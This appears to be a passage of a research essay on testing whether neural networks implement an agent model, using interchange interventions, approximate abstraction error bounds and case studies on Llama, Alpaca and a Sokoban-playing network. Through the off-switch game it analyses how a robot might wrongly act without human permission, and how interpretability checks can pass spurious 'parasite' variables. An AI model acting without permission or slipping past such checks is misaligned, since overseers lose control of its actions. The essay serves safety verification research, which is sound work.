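Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between any natural state and a steering threshold, and ε_max is the largest distance of any natural state from 0 along the steering direction. ε_spread is the largest difference along the separating direction between two inputs with the same answer.

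The map measures how far the source and base differ along the separating direction, multiplies this by a factor k, and moves the base that far along the steering direction. Inputs with different answers differ by more than 2δ_disc, and k must be large enough to push any state past the opposite threshold. Inputs with the same answer differ by at most ε_spread, and k must be small enough that the move crosses no threshold. The third condition guarantees that some k meets both requirements.

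For example, let δ_disc = 2, ε_spread = 1, ε_max = 1 and δ_steer = 3, so ε_gap = 2. Any k between 1 and 2 works. With k = 1.5, a swap between different answers moves the state by more than 6, from −1 to beyond 5. A swap between inputs with the same answer moves it by at most 1.5, to no further than 2.5.

None of these conditions requires the network to use the separating direction for the task. But in the proof, the output stays the same when base and source have the same answer, so the network must already follow the algorithm on ordinary inputs. A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify a difference. It requires δ_disc to exceed ε_max + δ_steer, and the example doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also limits the variation within each group of inputs.

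### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Using the language model pythia-1b, they first tested a rule that no competent speaker would follow, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Each alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear map of the first two coordinates, which allows stretching but is much more limited than an arbitrary linear map. They trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. Because the model doesn't follow the rule on ordinary inputs, they trained the maps so that swaps between subjects of the same gender would leave the verb's odds unchanged.

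The more flexible maps shifted the verb strongly in many layers, whereas plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. But plain rotations were not always safe, since in GPT-2 Medium they did about as well as the flexible maps, with best log-odds scores of 2.53 and 2.46. A score of 2.5 means the swap makes the target verb form about 12 times more likely relative to the other.

The second task tested a rule that, unlike the first, is a plausible description of a language model. The rule, taken from an interpretability benchmark, is that models add two-digit numbers using a carry-one variable, which is "yes" if the final digits sum to more than 9. For 27 + 64, the variable is "yes" and the answer is 91. If we swap in the "no" from 18 + 11, the answer should become 81. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier searches using rotations had failed to find the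 variable in it. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded in layer 20.

Three further results suggest that the two-dimensional subspace found by the map was a parasite. One came from ablation, which means removing a direction from the activations and checking what breaks. With the subspace removed, the model's accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% intact and an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. That drop is far too small for a variable that roughly half of all sums depend on. Language models can compensate for a missing component, so the team treats this as strong evidence but not proof.

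They also mapped the plane of the two coordinates. For each point, they moved a randomly chosen prompt there and recorded how its output changed. In both tasks, the inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, and the original prompts all sat in a region where the output did not change. For comparison, they made the same map for ordinary subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural prompts sat inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

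In the most telling test, they trained the same kind of map to make the carry-one signal add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, which no method of addition would do. Each choice succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps, so an IIA that high for carrying a ten is weak evidence that the model carries the ten this way. The team doesn't conclude that Llama lacks a carry-one variable, as it might store one non-linearly.

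### A false belief in the off-switch game

Network F, built by hand like the others, is network C plus one extra neuron, s. As in C, neurons k₁ and k₂ store only the decision. Neuron s is 1 when p exceeds 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and it has no outgoing weights.

A linear alignment map keeps s and replaces k₁ with k₁ − s/2. Swapping the first new coordinate copies s from the source and adds half the change in s to k₁. In the earlier test, which network C failed, the base had p = 0.6 and c = 1 and the source had p = 0.95 and c = 0.2. The swap raises s from −1 to 1 and k₁ from 0 to 1. The scores become 2 for acting and 1 for deferring, so F acts, as the agent would.

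So a direction that only separates high-p inputs from the rest can be mistaken for the belief p. Varying the cost c can reveal the error, depending on how much c varies. The agent's threshold for acting, 1 − c/10, is 0.9 only when c = 1. Suppose the base input has p = 0.6 and c = 3, and the source input has p = 0.8. After the swap, the agent would act, because 0.8 is above its threshold of 0.7. But s is −1 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing in F, which still defers.

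| Beliefs in the test | Costs in the test | IIA of network F |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | Always 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 or 0.95 | Anywhere between 0.5 and 4 | 100% |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | Anywhere from 0 to 5 | 75% |

The second row varies the cost a lot and still fails to expose F, because the agent's threshold always lies between the two beliefs.

### Inputs that can't tell two causes apart

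Network F passes at a cost of 1 because s and k₁ always agree there. A smaller network isolates the problem. It has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. It copies X₁ to X₃ and X₃ to the output, and X₂ has no effect on the output. The proposed description is a chain in which Y₁ sets Y₂ and Y₂ sets the output. We match Y₂ correctly with X₃ and Y₁ incorrectly with X₂.

If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the description passes the test. Its predictions hold on both inputs, and they still hold when we fix Y₂ and X₃ at either value. On the input (1, 0), the description predicts an output of 0, but the network gives 1.

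Adding the condition that X₁ equals X₂ makes the description's predictions correct, but it still attributes the output to the wrong input variable. Testing more inputs helps only with those inputs, since for any finite set we can build a second network that matches the first on all of them and differs on another.

In the off-switch game, X₁ might be a sign that a senior user made the request and X₂ a sign that the act is harmless. If the test set contains only harmless requests from senior users and harmful ones from junior users, a network that responds to seniority would pass the test for responding to its belief about harm. The theorem would then support the wrong prediction about how the network responds to a harmful request from a senior user.

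### Several true descriptions of one network

Several descriptions may pass a test even when it includes every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. The networks were small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several algorithms could align with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different subspaces of it. Several circuits also reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Parasite features can increase the number of descriptions that fit, but a description can be a parasite even when it is the only one that fits.

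Network A, which passed every test so far, has the same ambiguity. We have read h₁ = 10p as a belief p that the act is good, with stakes of +10 and −10. Another agent could always think good and bad outcomes equally likely but have stakes that vary with a single variable x, so that a good act is worth 20x to it and a bad one −20(1 − x). Acting is then worth 0.5 × 20x − 0.5 × 20(1 − x) = 20x − 10, and deferring is worth 10x − c. With x in place of p, these are exactly the first agent's values, so both agents fit every swap on h₁ and h₂ perfectly.

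New evidence that the act is probably good should raise the first agent's p but shouldn't affect the second agent, which cares only about how much is at stake. A designer who wants to make the robot defer more often by making it less certain is relying on the first description. To choose between the two descriptions, we would need a network that receives the probability and the stakes as separate inputs, and swaps that change one while keeping the other fixed.

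### What each check misses

Ablation can expose a parasite, but the result depends on what we remove. Deleting the neuron s from network F leaves every choice unchanged, which shows that F doesn't use it. But if we hold the alignment map's first coordinate at 0, with c = 1 and p between 0.5 and 1, k₁ becomes 0.5 on every input and F always defers. This looks like the damage from removing a real belief, but it happens because the map ties s to a neuron that F does use. Ablation can also make a genuine variable look unused if the network holds a second copy of it or compensates for its loss.

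Landscapes work well when the inputs separate along one direction and the output changes along another. In F at a cost of 1, the low-belief inputs lie at s = −1 and k₁ = 0, and the high-belief inputs lie at s = 1 and k₁ = 1. Each group sits inside the region of its own decision, as in the faithful example, so the landscape shows no problem. An input with p = 0.95 and c = 0.2 lies at s = 1 and k₁ = 0, in the region for deferring, which shows that the choice doesn't follow s.

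Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised particular cases, as the test with new names did for the untrained Pythia model. It catches parasites less reliably, because the separating direction may generalise well. *Parasite Features* trained a map to make a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. On words absent from the map's training data, the swap still made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. New inputs help more if they break a correlation, as the input (1, 0) does in the copying example.

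Testing variables that interact is more demanding, because a false belief has to combine with the cost in the same way as a real one. The agent model shows which combinations to try. We can pick pairs of beliefs and set the cost so that the agent's threshold falls between them in some tests and outside them in others. Network F quickly fails these tests. The method can't help with variables that the agent model leaves out, such as the user's seniority, and it can't distinguish between the two agents that fit network A, because they make identical predictions about p and c.

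## Approximate descriptions and the error a theorem can bear

Network F passed some of its tests without having a belief. More often, a network computes an approximation of the agent's belief. Trained networks rarely satisfy the abstraction equation on every intervention, so premise 3, that the agent model is a causal abstraction of the network, usually holds only approximately. Whether a theorem's conclusion still follows depends on how large the errors are and where they occur.

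### Measuring the gap

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the exact definitions to cases like this. Its running example is a simple model of El Niño that other researchers learned from detailed grids of wind speeds and sea surface temperatures. The model predicts the effects of a change in the wind only roughly, and most scientific models are similarly approximate.

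In their definition, we choose a distance d between complete states of the high-level model. The high-level model H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of the network L if, for every input and every permitted intervention i,

d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))) ≤ α

The two states being compared are the two sides of the abstraction equation. The gap between them is at most α, and the abstraction is exact when α is 0. Whoever makes the claim also chooses the distance d. For example, a researcher who doesn't care about wrong predictions of gender can give that variable a weight of 0.

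Network G, also built by hand, is a version of network A that slightly overestimates p. Its neurons are h₁ = 10p + 0.5 and h₂ = c, with the same output weights as A. Dividing h₁ by 10 gives a belief of p + 0.05, so G behaves like an agent whose belief is 0.05 too high. When c is 1, the agent acts if p is above 0.9, but G acts if p is above 0.85. Suppose that c is always 1, that 96% of inputs have p between 0.2 and 0.8, and that the other 4% are spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95. G then disagrees with the agent on 2% of inputs.

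| What we measure | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Choice (1 if different, 0 if the same) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Expected value lost | 0.5 | 0.005 |

IIA reflects the average error in the choice, so G scores 98%. The worst-case error is 1 for any network that ever disagrees, so it cannot distinguish G from a network that is always wrong.

Geiger and colleagues treat both measures as cases of one definition, which combines a function that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. IIA uses the average, whereas Beckers and colleagues use the maximum. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a model that handles only multiples of 10 describes ordinary addition with an average error of 4.5. If we round every number down, this average comes from an error of 10 for the 45% of pairs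 whose last digits add up to 10 or more, and an error of 0 for the rest.

Beckers and colleagues define measures between these extremes. One averages the error over inputs, then takes the worst intervention. If a network passes 99% of swaps on the belief and 81% of swaps on the cost, its IIA over an equal mixture is 90%, but its error on this measure is 19%. Another measure is the probability that the distance reaches a serious level β. They also let the low-level versions of one intervention have different probabilities. For example, setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes that very unlikely.

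### Errors near a threshold

At p = 0.86 and c = 1, acting is worth 7.2 to the agent and deferring is worth 7.6, so it defers. G computes 8.2 for acting and 8.1 for deferring, so it acts. The error changes the decision because the two options are almost equally good. At p = 0.5, the same error in the belief would not change the decision, because deferring is worth much more than acting.

An error of at most 0.05 in the belief can change the choice only if p is within 0.05 of a threshold. At c = 1 the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, so p must be between 0.05 and 0.15 or between 0.85 and 0.95. In the lower range, a mistake means the robot asks when it should have switched off, or the reverse, and either way it does not act without permission. In the upper range, a mistake can mean acting without asking the human.

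With 4% of inputs in the upper band and none in the lower one, any network whose belief is never off by more than 0.05 agrees with the agent on at least 96% of inputs. Any disagreement is about whether the robot bypasses the human, which is the question the off-switch theorem addresses. Within the upper band, G agrees with the agent on only 50% of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues remark that safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, while faithfulness matters less for others. Here the inputs that might require it are those around p = 1 − c/10, so a tester can report the score for that band separately.

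If the network's value for every option is within ε of the agent's, both make the same choice whenever the agent's best option beats every other by more than 2ε. This holds because the error can lower the best option's value by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε. G overstates the value of acting by 1 and of deferring by 0.5, so ε is 1, and the rule guarantees deferral only for p between 0.3 and 0.7. G actually matches the agent's deferral from 0.1 to 0.85, because its two errors partly cancel and the rule assumes the worst case.

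### Many decisions in a row

A network that agrees with the agent model on nearly every individual decision can still be unlikely to agree with it throughout a long task. If the two agree 99% of the time at each step, and disagreements are independent, the probability that they agree at all of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Agreement per step | Agreement on all 100 steps, if independent |
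|---|---|
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 95% |

Network G is in the first row. It has about a 13% chance of never wrongly acting without asking in 100 decisions drawn from the distribution above.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same unusual request causes every disagreement, and that request appears either throughout a task or not at all, the probability of complete agreement stays at 99%. If no task contains more than one disagreement, the probability could be as low as 0, since a 1% failure rate over 100 steps is enough for one failure in every task. A wrong step can also change what follows, as when a robot acts without permission and may end up in a situation that no test included, where the 99% figure doesn't apply.

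Agreement over many steps also requires more testing. The 300 passes that support a 1% limit on failures guarantee no more than the table's 37% chance of complete agreement over 100 independent steps. To support a 95% chance, the network has to pass about 5,800 swaps without a failure. The average may be good enough if mistakes are easy to undo, but not if one unauthorised act does lasting harm.

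### Simplifying in stages

Errors can also build up across levels of description. Researchers might first reduce a network to a circuit with a few dozen parts and then reduce the circuit to an agent model. They would like to infer the total error from the errors of the two stages.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, showed that under some common measures of error, two successive simplifications can each have a small error while their combination has a large one. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and a further simplification ignores the first. They measured each error with both machines at their highest setting, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The errors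 of the two stages were 0.22 and 0.39, but the error of the final model relative to the original was 1.52. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. They also proved that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each stage is arbitrarily small.

They proposed the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two distributions a value comes from. The distance between the distributions is the square root of the information the value gives about the coin flip. A model's error is the largest such distance over all interventions. They proved that the error of two stages together is never more than the sum of their errors. For the air conditioners, the stages have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and together they have an error of 0.37. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple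 Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses a similar worst-case error and counts an abstraction as consistent only if the error is 0.

Disagreement rates add up in the same way if the two tests use matching swaps. If a network disagrees with a circuit on 1% of swaps and the circuit disagrees with the agent on 1%, the network disagrees with the agent on at most 2%. This requires that the swaps used to test the circuit against the agent be the translations of those used to test the network against the circuit, with the same probabilities. Two scores of 99% from different test distributions don't guarantee this limit.

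Rischel and Weichwald object to distances like d because choosing one means deciding how important the high-level variables are before assessing the model. The objection is fair when nobody knows what the model is for. But an applicability claim has a purpose, and the theorem determines which differences matter, so a chosen distance seems better for this use.

Small changes to the network itself are harder to control. Suppose an agent model describes a network exactly, and someone then rounds the network's weights, which changes each activation by at most α. Beckers and colleagues prove that the agent model is a kα-approximate abstraction of the altered network, where k is the largest factor by which translation from the network to the agent model magnifies a difference. This factor can be large. In the network that compares two pairs of objects, the output neuron is 0 for "yes" and 0.01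 for "no", so changing it by 0.01 changes the answer by 1, and k is at least 100.

### Which theorems survive a small error

Some results become slightly weaker when a premise is slightly false. At c = 1, G's choices are worth at most 0.5 less to the human than the agent's choices, and the loss shrinks in proportion to the error in the belief. Richens and Everitt's theorem about world models allows for some regret and weakens in the same way.

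Other results fail outright, such as the one that an uncertain agent always defers when asking is free. Deferring beats acting by 10(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, so any error, however small, can change the decision when p is close enough to 1. With c = 0, G acts whenever p is above 0.95. Adding a margin repairs the result. A network whose belief is off by at most 0.05 defers whenever p is strictly between 0.05 and 0.95. This version excludes the cases in which the robot is most confident, and those may be the ones that worry a designer most.

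Theorems about optimal policies have the same weakness. Even if every optimal policy has some property, a policy that is only 1% worse may lack it. At c = 1 and p = 0.86, acting without permission lowers expected value by only 0.4, so a robot whose loss is bounded by 0.5 may still act without permission.

The definition of an agent that Jørgensen and colleagues use is also brittle. It requires best responses, so a system with a slightly inferior policy in just one context does not count as an agent. We could instead accept every policy within some tolerance of the best, but then theorems about exact best responses would need new proofs, and a large tolerance would include systems that we meant to exclude. For example, network D defers whenever p exceeds 0.1 and never acts. At c = 1 this falls at most 1 short of the best policy per decision, so a tolerance of 1 would count D's fixed rule as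 rational.

Their proof that no agent can emerge from independent mechanisms does not carry over to approximate abstractions. If the abstraction is only approximate, the high-level policy may vary slightly between contexts, and any variation is enough for a non-trivial agent, provided that the policies are rational. A version of the result that tolerates small variations might be provable.

To use a theorem with an approximate description, someone has to find each step in its proof that uses exact equality and replace the equality with a bound. This is easy for the off-switch calculation because it compares three short formulas. For a theorem that takes the limit of infinitely many steps or quantifies over every environment, the error might grow at each step until the bound is useless.

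### Describing different inputs differently

An average error of 2% could come from a network that fails on one kind of input or from one that fails occasionally on all kinds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used a measure that distinguishes these cases to study networks that judge how two sentences relate. The measure linked two of 1,000 examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. The score was the size of the largest group in which every pair was linked, so the abstraction held exactly within that group.

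For network G, the 98% of inputs on which it agrees with the agent form such a group. Suppose another network's failures fall at random on 1% of all swaps among 1,000 examples. Its IIA is 99%, higher than G's, but the largest such group almost certainly contains fewer than 250 examples. A theorem that needs an exact description would apply to most of G's inputs but to less than a quarter of the other network's.

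Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used different high-level models for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They used DAS to look for one intermediate quantity in each layer, which could be a single number, the sum of two or the sum of all three.

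Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. In layer 11, the last layer, they could find only the complete sum. In between, the models with a partial sum had middling scores. The sum X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so Z can't affect its computation at Y. The model with the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer, but it is trivial, since swapping the complete sum just copies the source's answer.

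Pîslar and colleagues inferred that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. Their combined model therefore assigns each input either to one of the simple models or to a model with no internal variables, which is always faithful because it has no internal structure to test. They call a hypothesis stronger if it assigns more inputs to models with internal structure. They report that combined models gave stronger hypotheses than single ones at every level of IIA, both for the addition task and for one in Boolean logic. The inference about the middle layers is plausible, but a poorly fitted rotation, or a variable that the network stores non-linearly, would also produce a middling score.

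With a combined model, instead of claiming that the agent model is 98% accurate, we can claim that it is accurate on a specified set of inputs and claim nothing about the rest. This is more useful for deciding where a theorem applies, provided that the rule for assigning inputs works on new ones. If we can only tell which group an input belongs to after seeing whether the swaps succeed, the combined model can't predict anything. For G, the rule simply excludes inputs with p from 0.85 to 0.9. The theorem then covers 98% of inputs, but all of the robot's unauthorised acts are in the other 2%.

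### Bounds from proofs

Swap tests estimate an error from samples, but a proof can bound it even for inputs that nobody has run. Gross and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this takes 16.8 million runs for 4 numbers with 64 possible values each. They instead used an explanation of how the network works to write a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy from the weights.

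*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method's aim as a bound that is as tight as possible, from a proof that takes as little computation as possible. The method can check an explanation from any source. The proof has to hold for the actual weights, so a wrong explanation makes the bound loose rather than false. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding of a network gives shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

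For the off-switch agent, suppose network A has 25 extra neurons that nobody can explain. From the weights, we can calculate that each shifts the belief by at most 0.01. Together they shift it by at most 0.25, so at c = 1 we can prove that the network defers for every p between 0.35 and 0.65. If we then discover that 20 of the neurons always cancel in pairs, the remaining 5 shift the belief by at most 0.05, and the guarantee widens to every p between 0.15 and 0.85.

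The example also shows the main obstacle that Gross and colleagues met, which they call compounding structureless errors. If the 25 neurons push in random directions, their combined effect is typically about √25 × 0.01 = 0.05, not 0.25. A worst-case proof can't use this, because it has to allow for an input on which they all push the same way. In a large network, thousands of small unexplained effects could add up to a bound that guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the guarantee to typical cases, but it would then no longer rule out the rare input on which the errors align.

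Their networks had one layer and only attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer's input. They couldn't shorten much of the part of the proof about what attention copies, and they say the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight. The method also bounds behaviour, so a proof would have to bound the gap between the network's variables and the agent's under swaps too if it were to support a theorem with premises about internal states. The advantage of a proof over sampling is that its bound can cover a whole band of beliefs around a threshold, where a sample may contain few examples.

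### A mistaken agent or a different algorithm

When a description fits a network 98% of the time, we can say that the network runs the described algorithm and sometimes errs, or that it runs another algorithm that usually gives the same results. Beckers and colleagues show that the first case can't always be treated as an exact agent plus some noise, because some approximate abstractions can't be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation.

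The pattern of failures is some evidence of whether they are really errors. If they are scattered and no simple rule predicts them, we lose little by calling them errors. If a simple rule does predict them, the network probably follows that rule. G's failures all lie between 0.85 and 0.9, and in each one G acts when the 0.9 threshold predicts it won't, so "G acts above 0.85" is a better description than "G acts above 0.9, with occasional errors".

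Even then, two agent models fit G perfectly. In one, G believes p + 0.05 and chooses as the theorem's agent would, given that belief. In the other, G believes p but adds 1 to the value of acting and 0.5 to the value of deferring. As with the two agents that fit network A, swapping h₁ or h₂ can't distinguish them. The theorem applies to the overconfident agent, since its proof holds for any belief, although the human gains less than she would from an agent with accurate beliefs. It doesn't apply to the agent with the bonuses, because that agent's utility differs from the human's. A designer would correct the first agent by calibrating its beliefs and the second by changing what it values.

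The two models give different thresholds for acting if the stakes change. Suppose a version of G receives the stakes as an input, and we raise them from ±10 to ±100 while c stays at 1. The theorem's agent then acts only when p is above 0.99. If G's belief is 0.05 too high, G acts when p is above 0.94. If G instead has fixed bonuses for acting and deferring, it acts when p is above 0.985, because the bonuses matter less at higher stakes.

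## Large models, planning networks and agents with memory and tools

The networks in the examples so far have a handful of neurons, and we know what each neuron does because we chose its function. Researchers have also run interchange interventions on language models with billions of weights. The high-level models in those studies were much smaller than the off-switch agent, and none described an agent weighing its options.

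### A price check in Alpaca

Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, trained to follow instructions. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues told it to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. As far as the team knew, nobody had yet applied causal abstraction methods to a large general-purpose language model.

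The team wrote four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly, and used DAS to look for their variables.

| What the high-level model stores | Variables tested | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 1 | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 2 | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
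| The midpoint of the range | 1 | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 1 | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base prompt has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 2.00, so the answer is no. The source prompt has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 5.00, which is above its lower bound. If we copy "above the lower bound" into the base, the first model predicts yes, because 2.00 is below 8.00. Alpaca passes if it now outputs yes.

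A rotation fitted on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.95 on prompts with the range 2.51 to 5.51. Putting irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the score only to 0.83. In a control search on a LLaMA model with random weights, the best score was 0.69, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0 on all of these checks.

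On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-boundary model still scored 0.71. The team suggests that Alpaca may process these prompts the same way and narrowly miss the right answer.

The price task resembles the off-switch game, in which the agent defers when p lies between c/10 and 1 − c/10. If the price were a belief and the range came from the cost of asking, the two-boundary model would describe network C, which stores two threshold checks, rather than network A, which stores the belief itself. None of the four models had a variable for the price.

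### How the number of tests grows

An exact IIA for k variables, each with its own source input, averages over every choice of one base input and k source inputs. With N inputs, there are N^(k+1) combinations. For 1,000 inputs, that is a million combinations for one variable, a billion for two, and a trillion for three. If we save the activations from the 1,000 source runs, each combination takes one more forward pass. At 1,000 passes per second, three variables would take about 32 years.

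Real tasks have far more than 1,000 inputs. With amounts in whole cents and the team's limits on the width of the range, the price task has about 250 million possible prompts. Swapping two variables gives roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ combinations of a base prompt and two source prompts, so testers have to sample. The Alpaca team also used only one source per swap, so it never took the two boundary checks from different source prompts.

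The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of combinations, so if 300 randomly chosen combinations all pass, that still supports a 1% limit on failures. But 1% of 10¹² is 10 billion combinations, and the sample gives no information about which ones fail.

Finding the mapping also takes more computation in a large model. Alpaca's layers each have 4,096 neurons, so a rotation has 16.8 million entries, and the team had to train a separate one for each layer and position in the text. They searched 7 of the 32 layers. In successful searches, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the layer's dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. That is many dimensions for a yes-or-no variable, given that a parasite feature needs only two directions.

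### A benchmark for mappings

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on equal terms. In the part on causal variables, the benchmark supplies the high-level model and the pairs of inputs, and researchers submit a mapping. The final score comes from a hidden test set. An applicability claim needs a similar division of labour when whoever supplies the mapping wants it to pass.

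The benchmark uses four language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for DAS on that model, in per cent, are:

| Task | Variable | DAS, best layer | DAS, average layer | Swapping the whole layer, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with the answer in the prompt | Position of the right answer | 91 | 77 | 68 |
| | Letter of the right answer | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Multiple choice, school science | Position of the right answer | 84 | 74 | 72 |
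| | Letter of the right answer | 99 | 88 | 100 |
| Facts about cities | Country | 64 | 58 | 53 |
| | Continent | 83 | 75 | 62 |
| | Language | 70 | 63 | 57 |
| Two-digit addition | Whether to carry a one | 65 | 54 | 45 |

The letter scores are the least informative, because copying an entire late layer also copies the source's answer. Position is a better test because the benchmark changes the letters in front of the choices. If the right answer is second in the source, the swap should make the model give whatever letter is second in the base. Swapping a whole layer often fails this test because it also copies the source's letter.

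For the facts about cities, the high-level model has separate variables for country, continent and language. Swapping the country should change the network's answer about the country but not its answers about the continent or language. Swaps found with DAS do this only moderately well.

The carry variable scored worst, and was at chance in Gemma-2 2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. *Parasite Features* later reached much higher scores with a more flexible map, but the variable it found was probably spurious. Mueller and colleagues also left out every input that the model answered wrongly, so the scores don't measure how the variables behave when the model makes a mistake.

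A follow-up competition later in 2025 had only one entrant for this part of the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this team added non-linear functions to DAS, which raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%. The best score for the carry variable stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may learn a variable that the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

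### Adding months in base 10

Researchers already knew that Llama represents the months as points around a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out what month is six months after August by a method other than moving six steps around that circle.

Their high-level model has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Swapping either of the first two with DAS gave an IIA above 95% just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Right after it, IIA dropped by about 80 points for the starting month and rose to nearly 100% for the resulting month. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

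These scores show where the model combines its inputs but not how. August is the eighth month, so the model could move around the circle from 8 to 2, or it could add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. To find out, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks:

- They copied the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months. Llama answered "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.
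- They copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Answers of this kind matched the predicted sum in over 60% of cases.

The second swap also shows where some errors arise. Llama often gives the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When the team copied its activations from such questions into an ordinary addition problem, the output was the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. So Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

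This is better evidence for a variable than a high score within one task. The team trained the mappings for sums and months separately, and never on swaps between the two, yet each mapping predicted what would happen in the other task. That is close to the predictive standard Geiger and colleagues propose.

The result may also explain the trouble with the carry variable. Llama seems to represent a sum as positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. For example, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle of 10 but not on the circle of 100. A model that adds this way can get both digits of the sum without computing whether to carry a one. The team traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that part of the layer. Replacing the positions with those of another number changed the answers reliably only when the team magnified the new positions tenfold,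 which suggests that Llama also uses other information about the sum.

### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

Researchers have found more agent-like variables in smaller networks that play games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game by trial and error. The network keeps an internal state from one move to the next and has no built-in planning procedure.

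They trained probes to read from this state which way the network would later push a box from each square. The box probe predicted over 90% of pushes 50 moves in advance. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations just enough for the probe to indicate a different direction.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy of the probe (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the move as intended | Same, if any one of the alternatives counts |
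|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the player's direction is fairly accurate, but changing what it reads rarely changes what the network does. The team also looked for a value for each plan but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

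A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described the same network in more detail and found that its plan is visible without probes. The state consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Overwriting the box channels with another direction changed the move accordingly in 86.3% of cases.

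They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the team removed the weights that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active.

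Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path to an estimate of its value, because path strength determines which alternative the network chooses and depends on targets and obstacles. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. But they point out that path strength doesn't include the penalty of 0.1 that the network received for every move in training. The network usually chooses a short path only because its two ends meet sooner. They used this fact to make the network take the longer of two paths.

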